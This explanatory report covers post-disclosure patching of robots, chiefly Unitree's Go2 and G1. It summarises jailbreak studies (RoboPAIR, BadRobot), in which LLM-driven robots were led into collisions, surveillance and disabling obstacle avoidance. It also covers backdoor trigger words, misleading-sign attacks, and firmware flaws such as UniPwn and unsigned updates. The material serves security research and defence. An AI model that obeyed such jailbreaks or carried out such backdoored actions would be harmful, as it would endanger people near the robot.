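# Patching robots after a security flaw is disclosed, and the limits of repairing learned models

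## What can be changed in a robot after it is sold

Patching a robot means changing its software after it has left the factory to fix a known security flaw. Computer makers have done this for decades, but robot makers have less practice, and a flaw in a machine with legs or arms can lead to injury. Many robots now contain a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to answer in ordinary language. Researchers have used prompts to make such robots perform movements that the models normally refuse. This behaviour comes from the model's training, so developers can't remove it by deleting a line of code.

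How much a maker can repair depends on where in the robot the flaw is. The Go2, a four-legged robot from the Chinese company Unitree, is a useful example because it takes spoken orders and more than one research group has analyzed it in detail. Unitree's product page, *New Creature of Embodied AI*, lists a starting price of $1,600 and a weight of about 15 kilograms.

### From a spoken command to the motors

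The Go2 can respond to a spoken request, such as to shake hands, in two ways. Unitree's 2023 manual describes a built-in voice module, missing from the cheapest version, with a fixed list of phrases and one action for each. "Shake hand" makes the robot stop and lift a front leg for two seconds. None of the listed commands depends on a language model. The other way is the robot's AI mode, in which the owner's words travel much further.

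*Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues, 2024) describes that longer route. The AI mode turns speech into text and sends it to one of OpenAI's GPT models in the cloud, together with a standing set of instructions for the robot. The instructions list 24 functions, small ready-made programs for things like rolling over or taking a picture. The model returns a few lines of code that call some of these functions, and the robot runs the code. It is less certain which GPT model is used. When the researchers asked, the reply was GPT-3.5, which fitted the feature's release date. Unitree's page for the phone app mentions only a "GPT large model", and the company may have switched models since 2024.

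The code then reaches the command interface, the set of orders that the robot accepts from other programs. The *Unitree GO2 Pro Embodied AI Stack Survey* (2026), a developer's overview, lists ready-made walking commands and control of single joints at this level. The middleware below it carries messages between the robot's parts. Unitree explains in its developer notes that the Go2 uses Cyclone DDS, an open-source message system. ROS 2, a widely used open-source toolkit for building robots, can run on the same system, so ROS 2 messages can steer the Go2 directly. Commands sent this way bypass the language model, so its learned refusals cannot stop them.

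Unitree did not write this layer alone, and the same is true of its larger machines. In *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot*, Mayoral-Vilches (2025) found open-source middleware beside proprietary control software in the company's G1 humanoid. A correction therefore has to pass from an open-source project through the robot maker to the robot, and it can be delayed on the way. In *Getting started*, a guide for users of its Go2, the University of Southampton asks them to stay on the ROS 2 release Foxy and not to change it themselves. The university may have sound reasons, since a new release can break programs that work. But the ROS 2 project ended support for Foxy in 2023, so the university can't count on it for further security fixes to that release.

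Updating a robot's firmware, the software on its own chips, involves the owner. Unitree makes users responsible for ensuring that the firmware is up to date before they use the robot. MyBotShop's *Unitree Go2 (EDU)*, a distributor's guide, describes how the owner starts the update manually in the phone app. Active Robots' *Unitree Go2*, a reseller's page, describes a robot that fetches its own upgrades "with user authorisation". The two sellers differ on how the update starts, but in both accounts the owner must at least approve it. AGIBOT, another robot maker, tells owners of its G2 to update promptly because software vulnerabilities create safety risks.

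A safety controller is the part of a robot, usually not learned, that enforces limits such as speed, force and emergency stop. The closest equivalents in the Go2's manual are a voice command that stops and locks the robot, and obstacle avoidance, which works only in the forward direction. Obstacle avoidance is on by default but can be turned off with the remote control. Robey and colleagues found that the language model can also turn it off, using one of the 24 functions it can call. They also tested a wheeled robot, the Clearpath Jackal, whose language model had no such access to the lower layers. The second arrangement seems more trustworthy, and it needs no advance in AI, because removing a function from a list is ordinary programming.

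The chain ends with twelve joint motors, which have their own small controllers. It is unclear how Unitree updates these. On the D1, another make of legged robot, the user updates the controller and motor firmware with a separate tool, after laying the robot prone as instructed in *D1 modules OTA*. The posture matters because a four-legged robot must rebalance 100 to 1,000 times a second, and a delay of 50 milliseconds can make it miss a step on the stairs (Sabouri, 2026, *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*). Unitree warns that a Go2 will fall heavily if it loses power while standing. So a legged robot can't restart whenever a download finishes, as a laptop can, and cutting the power is a poor response to an attack in progress.

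| Part of the Go2 | Who controls it | How it changes | What the owner must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone app | Unitree | A new version for the phone | Install it, unless the phone does so by itself |
| Account and cloud services | Unitree | Unitree changes its servers | Nothing |
| Language model | OpenAI, by the account of Robey and colleagues | OpenAI alters the model, or Unitree picks another | Probably nothing, and the owner may not notice |
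| Standing instructions and function list | Unitree | Unitree rewrites them, on a server or in the firmware (unclear which) | Nothing, or accept an update |
| Command interface | Unitree | Probably with the firmware | Accept the update; developers also renew their own tools |
| Middleware | Open-source projects, then Unitree | The project issues a correction and Unitree builds it in | Accept the update; users of ROS 2 also maintain their own copy |
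| Firmware | Unitree | Over-the-air update, meaning software sent through a network | Authorise or start it |
| Obstacle avoidance and lock command | Unitree | Probably with the firmware | Accept the update and leave avoidance on |
| Motor controllers | Unitree | Unclear; a separate tool on the D1 | Unclear; on the D1, run the tool |

Mayoral-Vilches (2025), in *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity*, criticizes robot makers for taking too little responsibility for security and leaving the burden to users. That criticism seems fair for the parts in the lower half of the table. The cloud parts are different, because a company can change them overnight for every robot at once. The language model is one of these cloud parts, so it is among the easiest parts of the Go2 to replace, though it is the hardest to correct.

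### Code flaws and learned flaws

A code flaw is a mistake in ordinary software or configuration that someone can locate and correct. For example, if a programmer had set the handshake to 20 seconds instead of the 2 given in the manual, the robot would stand with a paw in the air for twenty seconds. To fix this, a developer would change the number to match the manual, test the handshake and send out an update. The mistake would be gone once the owner installed it.

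A learned flaw is unwanted behaviour that comes from a model's training rather than from a particular line of code. Suppose the owner asks the AI mode to greet a visitor politely, and the robot bows. The next day the owner words the request slightly differently, and the robot wiggles its hindquarters. The program that performs the wiggle works correctly. The odd choice came from the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusted together, and no single weight holds the rule for greeting visitors. Unitree could add a sentence about manners to the standing instructions, or OpenAI could train the model on more examples of polite greetings. Either might make the wiggle rarer, but nobody has a list of all the ways to ask for a greeting or the right response to each, which may be different at a children's party.

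The same gap exists for dangerous behaviour. Robey and colleagues point out that an order to walk forward is harmless in an empty room and harmful when somebody stands in the way. A maker therefore can't write a fixed list of forbidden orders. It would have to specify which orders are wrong in which surroundings, and those depend on the buyer's home or factory. This also makes it hard to repair a jailbreak, an input that makes a model do what it was trained or instructed to refuse. A maker can block the wording that a researcher reported without knowing how many other wordings would work.

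Flaws in a robot's code can be hard to separate from flaws in its learned models. Huang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, examined the Go2 from the phone app down to the firmware and found ten weaknesses. Nine involve ordinary software, configuration and access to the hardware, such as poor checks on who owns a robot. The tenth looks learned. The robot refused inappropriate requests in English but answered equivalent ones in Chinese with insults and unsafe talk. They warn that the same trick might also cause unsafe movement, but they report no test of this. They suspect that the two languages pass through different filters or different models. If the Chinese route is simply missing a filter, then part of this flaw is in the code and has a straightforward repair, but an outsider can't easily tell how large a part.

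Some code flaws need a new design because no single line is wrong. Huang and colleagues found that setting up a Go2 relied, by design, on one secret that every unit shared. An engineer can still say what the right design would be, a separate key for each robot, and Sabouri reports that Spot, the robot dog from Boston Dynamics, already has one. Makers have no such example to copy when fixing a model's behaviour. Where a maker can state an exact rule, such as a top speed near people, it is better to enforce it in code outside the model.

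### The vocabulary of repair and disclosure

Security engineers distinguish patches from mitigations. A patch removes the cause of a flaw, while a mitigation leaves the cause in place but makes the flaw harder to exploit or less harmful. Giving every Go2 its own key would be a patch for the shared secret, and advising owners to set up the robot only where no stranger is within radio range would be a mitigation. A guardrail is a separate check on a model's inputs, plans or outputs, such as a small program that checks the generated code before the robot runs it and blocks anything that would switch off obstacle avoidance. However well it works, a guardrail only mitigates the flaw in the model, because the model would still write the dangerous line when someone asked in the right way. Companies can call all of these changes "updates", so owners learn little from the word about which kind they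 received.

A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) entry is a public identifier for one known vulnerability in a product, consisting of a year and a number. It often comes with a severity score from 0 to 10 under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), where 9.0 and above is critical. The base score depends on how an attacker gets in (for instance, over a network or only with physical access), how difficult the attack is, whether it requires an account or some help from the victim, and how much it damages the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability. The base score has no separate measure of bodily harm. Version 4.0, from 2023, lets an assessor record a danger to people, but only outside the base score. A flaw that lets an attacker walk a 15-kilogram robot into a toddler can therefore get the same base score as one that lets an attacker wipe a web server.

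Coordinated disclosure means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it before publishing it. The embargo is the agreed period between the private report and publication. The usual argument for an embargo is that it protects owners while a patch is being prepared. With a robot, it can be hard to decide whom to tell. Someone who finds a flaw in the Go2's AI mode might write to Unitree, OpenAI or both, and a flaw in the middleware also concerns every other maker that uses it.

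### Planners and direct controllers

The Go2's language model decides what the robot should do and writes code for it, while conventional control software handles the walking. A person or a program can read that code before the robot moves. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and instructions directly into robot movements, so there is no code to read first. Robey mentions an early example, Google DeepMind's RT-2, in *Jailbreaking your friendly, garden-variety, bomb-carrying robot dog*. RT-2 controls an arm. For each camera image, it outputs a short row of numbers for how far to shift and turn the hand and how wide to open the gripper.

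A guardrail can search a planner's code for a forbidden function, but it has nothing comparable to search for in a movement command such as "two centimetres to the left". Each small movement may be harmless on its own, and any harm depends on where a few dozen of them lead and what the hand is holding. A maker can still check the instruction before it reaches the model, and a safety controller can still cap speed and force or keep the arm out of a zone. Between those two steps, however, the maker can no longer inspect what the robot is about to do. Some newer systems put a language-model planner on top of a vision-language-action model, or have the model write a line of text before it moves. This gives the maker something to inspect again, although the movement may not match the text.

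A readable plan helps a guardrail most when the danger shows in the plan itself, as with the switch for obstacle avoidance, and much less when the danger is in the robot's surroundings. A checker that reads "Walk forward, sit down" can't tell from it who is standing in front of the robot or what someone has strapped to its back. Updating also differs. A company can replace a model in the cloud for all its robots at once, but a vision-language-action model that runs on the robot's own computer has to be downloaded to each machine, and changing its weights may change movements that had nothing to do with the flaw.

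A maker that receives a report of a security flaw in one of its robots has to find out how much of the flaw it can remove from the machines already in use, and how much it can only make rarer or less harmful. It also has to decide when to tell the public, which gets harder the more of the flaw it cannot remove.

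## Case reports of jailbroken robots and the repairs open to their makers

Robey and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania jailbroke a self-driving model from NVIDIA, a wheeled robot from Clearpath Robotics and Unitree's Go2. In 2024 they sent a draft of their paper to the three makers and to leading AI companies, then published it that October. The language models they attacked are now old, but the study is still a good place to start because it covers a robot that anyone can buy.

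### The RoboPAIR study

RoboPAIR, the team's attack program, uses one language model to attack another. The attacking model writes a request, and the robot's model responds. Two more models then grade the response, one for how harmful it is and the other for whether the robot could run its code. The attacking model receives the grades and tries again, up to ten times. PAIR, an older program for attacking chatbots, works similarly but doesn't check the code. When the researchers used PAIR on robots, it often produced stories or calls to functions that the robot didn't have.

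The researchers had a different level of access to each system. NVIDIA's Dolphins, a model that writes a driving plan from a short traffic video, is open, so an attacker can read its weights. For the Clearpath Jackal, they knew the model (GPT-4o), its instructions and the layout of the system. With the Go2, they could only talk to the robot, but they got it to reveal its standing instructions. They then prepared their requests on OpenAI's models and read them aloud into the phone app.

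Each system faced seven harmful tasks. For Dolphins these were driving plans, such as hitting a bus or crossing a busy crosswalk without stopping. The Jackal and the Go2 shared a list that included colliding with a person, blocking an emergency exit, entering a forbidden zone, secretly watching people and finding a place for a bomb. The researchers tried each way of asking five times per task, or 35 times per system.

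| Way of asking | Dolphins | Jackal | Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5 of 35 | 1 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| Asking again with fewer details | 35 of 35 | 32 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| Fixed template written by hand | 33 of 35 | 30 of 35 | 31 of 35 |
| PAIR | 9 of 35 | 5 of 35 | 17 of 35 |
| RoboPAIR | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The perfect scores come from only seven tasks, each repeated five times, so they cover less than they appear to. An attack on Dolphins also counted as a success if the model wrote a dangerous plan, even though no car moved, whereas the Go2 had to carry out the action. PAIR's low score on the Jackal is not reassuring, because it came from requests that misused the robot's functions.

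The row about asking again may matter more to a maker than the one about RoboPAIR. After a refusal, the researchers asked for the same movements without mentioning their purpose, and the Go2 obeyed 34 times out of 35. It's hard to call that an attack, because owners routinely ask a robot dog to walk forward and sit down. Robey and colleagues conclude that such robots are unaligned even when nobody is trying to trick them. Unitree would still have this problem if it blocked every wording that RoboPAIR found.

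It is unclear what the companies did with the report. Robey and colleagues thank all three makers for "thoughtful dialogue" before publication. Wojcik (2024) wrote in the university's announcement, *Penn Engineering Research Discovers Critical Vulnerabilities in AI-Enabled Robots*, that Penn was working with the companies on testing their safety protocols. The three makers did not answer Choi's questions for *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots*, an article in the magazine IEEE Spectrum. None of these accounts describes a change to a product. Two years later, none of the makers seems to have made a fix, security notice or retest public.

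Unitree may still have changed the model without announcing it. Travel China's *Come and Check Out This Ultra-Cool Tech Dog* (2025), a December shop listing that gives Unitree's store as its source, mentions only a "GPT large model", so outsiders can't tell whether the success rates from 2024 still apply.

### BadRobot and the gap between words and actions

In *BadRobot*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) attacked a system they built themselves. A language model took input from a microphone and a camera, then returned a spoken reply and a list of actions for a robot arm. They presented the work in 2025 at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Like the Penn team, they describe their attack as the first of its kind. Both claims may be right, since Zhang's arm ran laboratory software and the Go2 was a finished product.

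Researchers tested three kinds of attack on a robot arm controlled by a language model. One gives the model a role to play, and another describes the movements without naming the harm. The third exploits cases where the model refuses in words but still fills in the list of actions, which the arm then carries out. A programmer could fix part of this last problem in ordinary code by making the arm ignore any actions that come with a refusal, but the model would still write them.

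The team wrote 277 harmful requests for the tests. With GPT-4-turbo, plain requests produced the forbidden action 25% of the time, role-play did so 83% of the time, and the other two attacks each did so about 65% of the time. Jailbreaks written for chatbots worked 14% of the time or less, and with these the model tended to stop responding as a robot. On real arms, the team's attacks succeeded in about 69% of tests, compared with 23% for plain requests.

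Zhang and colleagues also shared their findings with robot makers and AI developers before publication. They write that some protections "might be implemented" as a result, which could make their numbers hard to reproduce, but they don't name any company that made a change.

### Public demonstrations in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, at the GEEKCON hacking contest in Shanghai, two researchers from the security company Darknavy took over a Unitree humanoid with a spoken command, then used it to take over other robots. According to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025), the flaw was in the robot's built-in language-model agent, the program that lets the model act on requests. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* mentions wireless links as another way in. Both articles are short second-hand accounts.

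In *Skynet Starter Kit*, the summary of a talk for a German hacker congress, Qu, Xu and Xiao write that a single sentence jailbreaks the agent and leads to root access, meaning full control of the robot's computer. They say that this, together with a flaw in Unitree's cloud service, gave them control over any Unitree robot on the internet. Another version, on the website of the congress organiser CCC, limits that claim to the G1 humanoid. Neither version gives a success rate.

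In this case the jailbreak exploited a learned flaw, the model's willingness to write a bad command. The robot then ran that command with full rights, which is a code flaw that Unitree can patch by giving the agent an account with very few rights. The same sentence might still make the robot dance or walk when it shouldn't, but it would no longer give an attacker access to the camera and the whole computer.

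Other takeovers that look similar on video may involve no language model. In December 2025 Qu took control of a Unitree humanoid in front of a journalist. Qiao (2025), in *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn*, reports that the robot stopped obeying its controller after about a minute and rushed at the journalist, swinging its fist. Darknavy explained that the hacker takes control remotely and then drives the motors directly, which is an ordinary software compromise. A flaw in a robot's AI chat program can also be an ordinary software bug. Хакер's *Баги в роботах Unitree G1 EDU позволяют получить root-права* (2026) describes one in the G1 EDU, where the chat component mishandled file paths.

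VicOne, a company that sells security for cars and robots, showed a different kind of attack at a Taiwanese conference in 2026. Its staff had trained a robot dog to make a heart with its front legs when it saw a picture of a smiling woman and to take a fighting pose when it saw a picture of a boxer. They then put a flyer with large words about combat in front of the woman's picture, and the dog punched. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* relies largely on the company's chief executive, who says that a flyer is enough to turn a friendly robot violent. The claim comes from a vendor that had trained the model itself and taught it to punch, and the article reports no success rate and no test on a robot as its maker sells it.

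The general idea has better support. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) announces a peer-reviewed study in which signs and posters changed the decisions of systems that read their surroundings. Such an attacker doesn't need to speak to the robot or have an account.

Popular Science's *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* describes how researchers at Binghamton University made a robot "cut" a plastic hand instead of an apple, work they presented at a robotics conference in 2026. They used a backdoor, which differs from a jailbreak in that someone tampers with the model beforehand so that a secret word changes its plan. One of the researchers warns in Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* that many robot companies use models trained by others and could install a tampered one without knowing. This learned flaw has a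 fairly clean repair if the maker notices it and can get an untampered copy of the model.

Researchers or security companies carried out all of these attacks. Qiao also mentions a foot injury at an unnamed company and a four-legged robot that ran into children at a Beijing trade fair, but doesn't link either accident to an attack.

### What a maker can change after a report

Some repairs to the Go2 are up to Unitree and others to OpenAI. The repair times below are estimates based on where each part runs. Neither company seems to have published any.

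| Repair | Who can make it on the Go2 | Probable time |
|---|---|---|
| Change the standing instructions | Unitree | Hours if they are on a server, weeks if they are in the firmware |
| Switch to another model | Unitree | Days or weeks, mostly for testing |
| Retrain the model | OpenAI, or Unitree through a service that OpenAI offers | Weeks or months |
| Add a guardrail | Unitree, while OpenAI can filter text | Days for a word filter, months for a check that uses the sensors |
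| Remove commands | Unitree | Days, plus the owner's update if the list is in the firmware |
| Require authentication or confirmation | Unitree | Weeks, plus the owner's update |
| Suspend an account | Unitree for one owner, OpenAI for Unitree as a whole | Minutes |
| Withdraw the AI mode | Unitree, or OpenAI by ending Unitree's access | Minutes or hours |

**Instructions.** The model's instructions are easy to change, and in 2024 they could have been much better. The translation that Robey published describes the robot as docile and gives correct execution of commands "absolute priority". It has no rule about keeping people safe. Adding one would probably stop some of the blunt requests that still got through, but only three of 35 did. It would be much less effective against a request that sounds harmless. Unitree could also tell the model to take a picture before every walk and look for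 people. That might help a little, but it would make the robot dog very slow.

A maker can switch to another model, and the BadRobot results suggest that the choice matters. Role-play worked 88% of the time on GPT-3.5-turbo and 45% on GPT-4o. But RoboPAIR succeeded in all 35 attempts on the Jackal, which also ran on GPT-4o. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough. RoboPAIR probably did better because it kept revising its requests until one worked, while BadRobot's role-play used prepared wording. A maker that switches models should therefore test the new one with an attack that can adapt, and check that the robot still moves properly. Keeping the model's name secret won't help much. Robey and colleagues prepared one set of RoboPAIR requests on GPT-3.5 and another on GPT-4, and both sets worked on the Go2 every time.

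Retraining changes the model itself, but the effect can be uneven. When Zhang and colleagues tested an open model given extra training on experience from a simulated world, requests that hid the harm succeeded less often (49% instead of 60%), but role-play succeeded more often (46% instead of 40%). It is also unclear who would do the retraining. Robey and colleagues point out that a model provider may not want to retrain a large model for one customer's robot, and that a robot company may lack the equipment and staff.

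Unitree could add a guardrail that checks the request, the code the model generates, or both. Zhang and colleagues tested a program that compares the model's words with its planned actions. It cut the success rate of the attack that exploits a mismatch between the two from 36% to 21%. It barely affected requests that hid the harm, which fell from 60% to 58%, because in those cases the words and actions agree. A text filter has a similar weakness, because the text doesn't show the robot's surroundings. A guardrail with access to the camera could catch more, but it would be another learned model that someone might fool.

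**Removing commands.** Unitree could take away the model's ability to switch off obstacle avoidance. This repair has the clearest benefit, because no prompt could then make the model call that function. The other commands are harder to remove. Covert surveillance on the Go2 needed only walking, lying down, taking a picture and answering a question about it, and Unitree advertises some of these abilities. Restricting the model also doesn't necessarily prevent jailbreaks. RoboPAIR succeeded every time on the Jackal, even though that robot's model couldn't access the sensors or the low-level controls. Removing commands still reduces the damage a jailbreak can do, even if jailbreaks work just as often.

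**Authentication and confirmation.** If the robot took orders only from its owner, a passer-by could no longer command it. This would help against attacks like those on the Jackal and the Go2, which required physical access to the robot. It would not stop an owner who wants to misuse the robot, or protect against text that the camera picks up. Requiring the owner's confirmation works better against the flyer, because an owner surprised by the dog's request to punch would refuse. People soon tire of such requests and approve everything, so Unitree should require confirmation only for a few risky actions.

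**Suspending an account** stops an abuser from using the AI mode, but only after somebody has noticed the abuse. The person still has the robot and its remote control, and can probably open another account. OpenAI may not be able to single out one owner if all the requests arrive through Unitree. Its only quick option would then be to cut off every Go2.

**Withdrawing the feature.** Turning off the AI mode ends the jailbreak completely because it leaves no language model to manipulate. The Go2 would remain more usable than most products after such a change, since it would still have its remote control and, on most versions, the fixed voice commands. Owners would lose something they paid for, and any code flaws elsewhere in the robot would remain. A company that can switch off a service quickly may also choose to wait. Unitree withdrew a compromised key for a cloud service on the older Go1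 more than a year after a researcher had publicly warned about it, according to Heise's *Security vulnerabilities in robot dog Unitree Go1 enable takeover*.

### Who is responsible for the Go2

OpenAI controls the model's weights but knows little about where the robot is, who is nearby or what it is carrying. Unitree has the sensors, the function list and the owner accounts, but it can't correct the model directly. Each company could reasonably say that a repair needs something only the other has, and outsiders don't know what their contract says about this. Unitree still seems to have more of the work to do, because it can make most of the repairs in the table and it decided what the model could control.

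If a report like Penn's arrived today, Unitree could start by removing the switch for obstacle avoidance and adding a safety rule to the instructions. It could turn off the AI mode wherever people might get hurt, at least until it has tested the changes. Authentication and a better guardrail would take longer. Meanwhile, OpenAI could use the reported requests to train its next model, which would also help its other customers. But a new model may write different code for the same order, so OpenAI would need to warn Unitree before the change.

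The companies also need to check that a repair covers every version of the product. Unitree notes that use of the Go2's GPT feature varies by country or region, and Huang and colleagues suspected that English and Chinese requests went through different filters or models. A repair might therefore reach some owners and miss others. Repairs that need new firmware can also take longer. In July 2026 Unitree fixed a fault in its cloud service that affected the G1 EDU, but a month later The Hacker News could not confirm which firmware release, if any, fixed the flaws in the robot itself (*Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE*, 2026).

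Owners can do very little about the model, yet Unitree's terms for robot dogs require users to take responsibility for their own actions and "all consequences arising therefrom". That seems fair when an owner straps a weapon to a Go2, but much less fair when a stranger jailbreaks the robot, because the owner can't inspect the model or its instructions. Unitree could at least publish the date and purpose of each change to the AI mode, so that researchers would know when to test it again.

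## Case reports of software flaws in robots and how they were fixed

Flaws in ordinary code are easier to track than jailbreaks, because researchers record which firmware versions they tested and a maker can name the version that fixes them. Between September 2025 and August 2026, researchers published four sets of such flaws in Unitree's robots. The company became much easier to deal with during that year, but it is still hard to find out which flaws have been fixed.

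### UniPwn

UniPwn is a group of flaws that Andreas Makris, Kevin Finisterre and Konstantin Severov found in Unitree's Go2 and B2 robot dogs and its G1 and H1 humanoids. An owner connects one of these robots to Wi-Fi by sending it the network's name and password over Bluetooth Low Energy, a short-range radio link. The robot should accept these only from its owner, but every robot used the same encryption keys, which Makris had posted on X in July 2025. The firmware then passed the name and password unchecked to a script that had full rights over the robot's computer, a type of flaw called command injection. Anyone in radio range could therefore run their own commands on the robot. IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) reports the researchers' warning that an infected robot could find and infect others nearby without human help.

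The mistake affected four models because they share software. According to GCVE, a public vulnerability database, all of Unitree's firmware comes from one code base, with one main branch for the G1 and another for the Go2. The shared code should also make the repair easier, since Unitree can reuse most of a correction from one branch in the other.

The researchers first wrote to Unitree on 14 May 2025. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Unitree robots* (2025) describes early talks about a possible reward and reports that Unitree took two weeks to create an email address for security reports. On 20 July Unitree indicated that a fix might take years. That date comes from *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a notice by Austin Hackers Anonymous (AHA!), a group that can issue CVE numbers. Unitree stopped replying that month, and on 20 September the researchers published the flaws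 with a working demonstration. According to PC Gamer, they complained that the company had given them no timeline for a repair, and its July estimate was arguably too vague to count as one.

Unitree responded more quickly after the flaw was published. On 29 September it announced that it had "completed the majority of the fixes" and would send them out soon, but on 7 October AHA! confirmed that recent updates did not address the flaw. Both statements can be true, because Unitree may have finished a fix but still needed to test it on four kinds of robot. Unitree also did not specify which fixes it had completed. Owners' robots remained as vulnerable as before, and by then the method of attack was public.

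It is unclear whether or when Unitree fixed the flaw. AHA! lists tests on Go2 firmware up to 1.1.8 and G1 firmware up to 1.4.4. *CVE-2025-35027*, an entry in the database of INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, gives the same two version numbers as upper limits and extends them to the B2 and the H1. These may be only the newest versions that existed at the time of the tests, so they don't prove that the next version fixed the flaw.

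In May 2026, *The Dark Side Of Unitree Robot Dogs* (Posch, 2026) reported that the video maker Benn Jordan could still run commands on a Unitree robot dog through the field for the Wi-Fi password. Posch doesn't mention the firmware version, and the dog may have come with old software, so the report isn't evidence that a patch failed. It does suggest that buyers can't assume such a robot is safe out of the box.

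Several separate mistakes made UniPwn possible, and MITRE and AHA! assigned them four CVE numbers. AHA! explains that properly checking who is connecting would keep strangers out, but any legitimate user could still gain full control because the script would keep running with full rights. Two scripts also contained the same kind of mistake, so a programmer could correct one and overlook the other. Unitree could therefore complete most of the fixes and still leave a way in.

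AHA! estimated a severity of 7.3 out of 10 for its part of UniPwn. The estimate assumes that the attacker needs a login, which AHA! calls somewhat misleading. It also assumes that the attack does not affect the robot's availability, although the researchers' demonstration restarted the robot.

Owners could do little while they waited. Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of the robot security company Alias Robotics, told IEEE Spectrum that they should use an isolated Wi-Fi network and turn off Bluetooth. But if the isolated network has no internet connection, the robot also stops receiving over-the-air updates, including the one that would fix the flaw. Makris mentioned a worse problem: an attacker could plant a program that blocks new firmware without the owner noticing, so a later patch may never take effect even if the owner tries to install it.

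### Updates that anyone could alter

Makris found another flaw in the updates themselves. Unitree encrypts its firmware packages, but the update program on the robot contains everything needed to work out the encryption key. Someone who extracts the key can decrypt a package, change its contents and re-encrypt it, and the robot can't distinguish the result from a genuine package. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-1442* (2026) suggests that Unitree use digital signatures instead. The company would sign each package with a private key that never leaves its offices. The robot would hold only the matching public key, which can check a signature but can't create one.

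AHA! reserved the CVE number on 26 January 2026 and made the flaw public on 26 February, along with a tool for opening and repacking the files. The flaw appears to affect every product that Unitree was selling then. Nobody had publicly shown how to install an altered package on someone else's robot without the owner's knowledge, which makes the flaw less alarming. It is more useful to an attacker who already has access to a robot, since altered firmware could contain a backdoor that survives later updates.

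Nobody told Unitree beforehand. AHA!'s stated reason was "past hostility to vulnerability disclosure communications". That was understandable after UniPwn, but it was a weaker reason by the time AHA! used it, because Makris approached the group on 30 December 2025, six weeks after Unitree had opened an official programme for security reports, and two other researchers were already getting prompt answers. Makris and AHA! could also have written to Unitree with little effort, and the company needed time for the repair. It had to design a new package format and then deliver the signature check to existing robots in the old, insecure format.

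A signature check would also make owners depend entirely on Unitree's updates. AHA! points out that hobbyists can use the weakness to change their own machines. An owner who no longer trusts the company could, for instance, remove the vulnerable script. Mayoral-Vilches remarked about Unitree's robots that "you need to hack the robot to secure it for real". A signature check is probably still better for most buyers, who will never modify the firmware. Unitree doesn't seem to have announced one.

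### Two flaws in the Go2's programming feature

In October 2025, Olivier Laflamme and a colleague who goes by Ruikai bought a Go2 and spent a week attacking it. The robot's phone app lets owners assemble small programs from ready-made blocks and start them with a button on the remote control. One component on the robot runs these programs with full rights. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two ways to give this component a program the owner didn't write.

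The first flaw, CVE-2026-27509, was that the component accepted programs from messages on the robot's network without authenticating the sender. Laflamme reported this to Unitree on 29 October. The company replied the next day and asked him to try again on firmware 1.1.11, since he had used 1.1.7. The attack no longer worked because the newer firmware suppressed the messages it relied on. Later that day, the two researchers reached the same component through a second flaw, CVE-2026-27510. The app keeps the owner's programs in a database on the phone, and the robot ran them without checking for changes. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-27510* explains that the attacker needs access to the phone and that the altered program runs when the owner next presses the assigned button.

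Version 1.1.11 therefore blocked one way in but left the weak component unchanged, which makes it a mitigation by the usual definitions. It helped somewhat, because getting hold of the owner's phone is harder than joining the robot's network. Unitree had already released that version when Laflamme wrote, so it was not a failed response to his report. He doesn't explain why the company suppressed the messages. Unitree may have done so as follow-up work after UniPwn, or for an unrelated reason.

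Unitree reproduced both attacks by 18 November. On 24 February 2026, 113 days after receiving the evidence, it sent out version 1.1.13, which addresses the altered programs. It also tightened its review of programs that owners share in its online marketplace, where a malicious one could have reached many robots. It is uncertain how well these measures work, because Laflamme did not retest a fix that Unitree mentioned in December, and his statement about 1.1.13 relies on what the company told him.

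The first flaw will probably stay in the EDU version of the Go2, which Unitree makes for universities and developers. These customers want to send the robot their own commands, which the open message channel lets them do. Unitree could put a login on the channel, but customers might then have to change their programs. Perhaps a switch that is off by default would satisfy both sides. For now, a laboratory with an EDU robot should treat everyone on the robot's network as someone who can control it.

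Laflamme praises Unitree's security team as prompt and respectful, a marked change from the UniPwn correspondence a few months earlier. But the company made one serious mistake. He had sent his report through a private link meant only for Unitree, and in early November a researcher at a Chinese security laboratory posted it on X. Laflamme believes the researcher meant no harm, and the post soon disappeared. Still, a leak like this can give attackers instructions months before any owner has a patch, and it gives other researchers a reason to tell the company less.

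### UniBLEed

Laflamme then spent about three months on the G1 humanoid. On 27 August 2026 he published, under the name UniBLEed, two ways to take full control of the EDU version. One exploits faulty handling of file names in the robot's AI chat component and works from the local network. The other begins over Bluetooth, again through the Wi-Fi setup.

Paganini (2026), in *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next*, explains why the Bluetooth attack also involved Unitree's servers. The robot would give any nearby device an encrypted package containing the robot's key. Only Unitree could decrypt the package, but its servers did so for any customer with a free account, whether or not they owned the robot. With the key, an attacker could reach the Wi-Fi setup and take full control through a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than fits in the space reserved for it.

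Laflamme showed that one hacked G1 could attack another in the same room. He had only two robots, so nobody knows how far such an attack would spread through a warehouse. He says an intruder could also switch off collision detection on the robot, which weighs about 90 pounds, so this safety function is only as secure as the computer it runs on. The intruder could also use the code flaw to install a learned one, by replacing the robot's onboard AI models with tampered versions. A later firmware patch might close the original hole but leave the tampered models in place.

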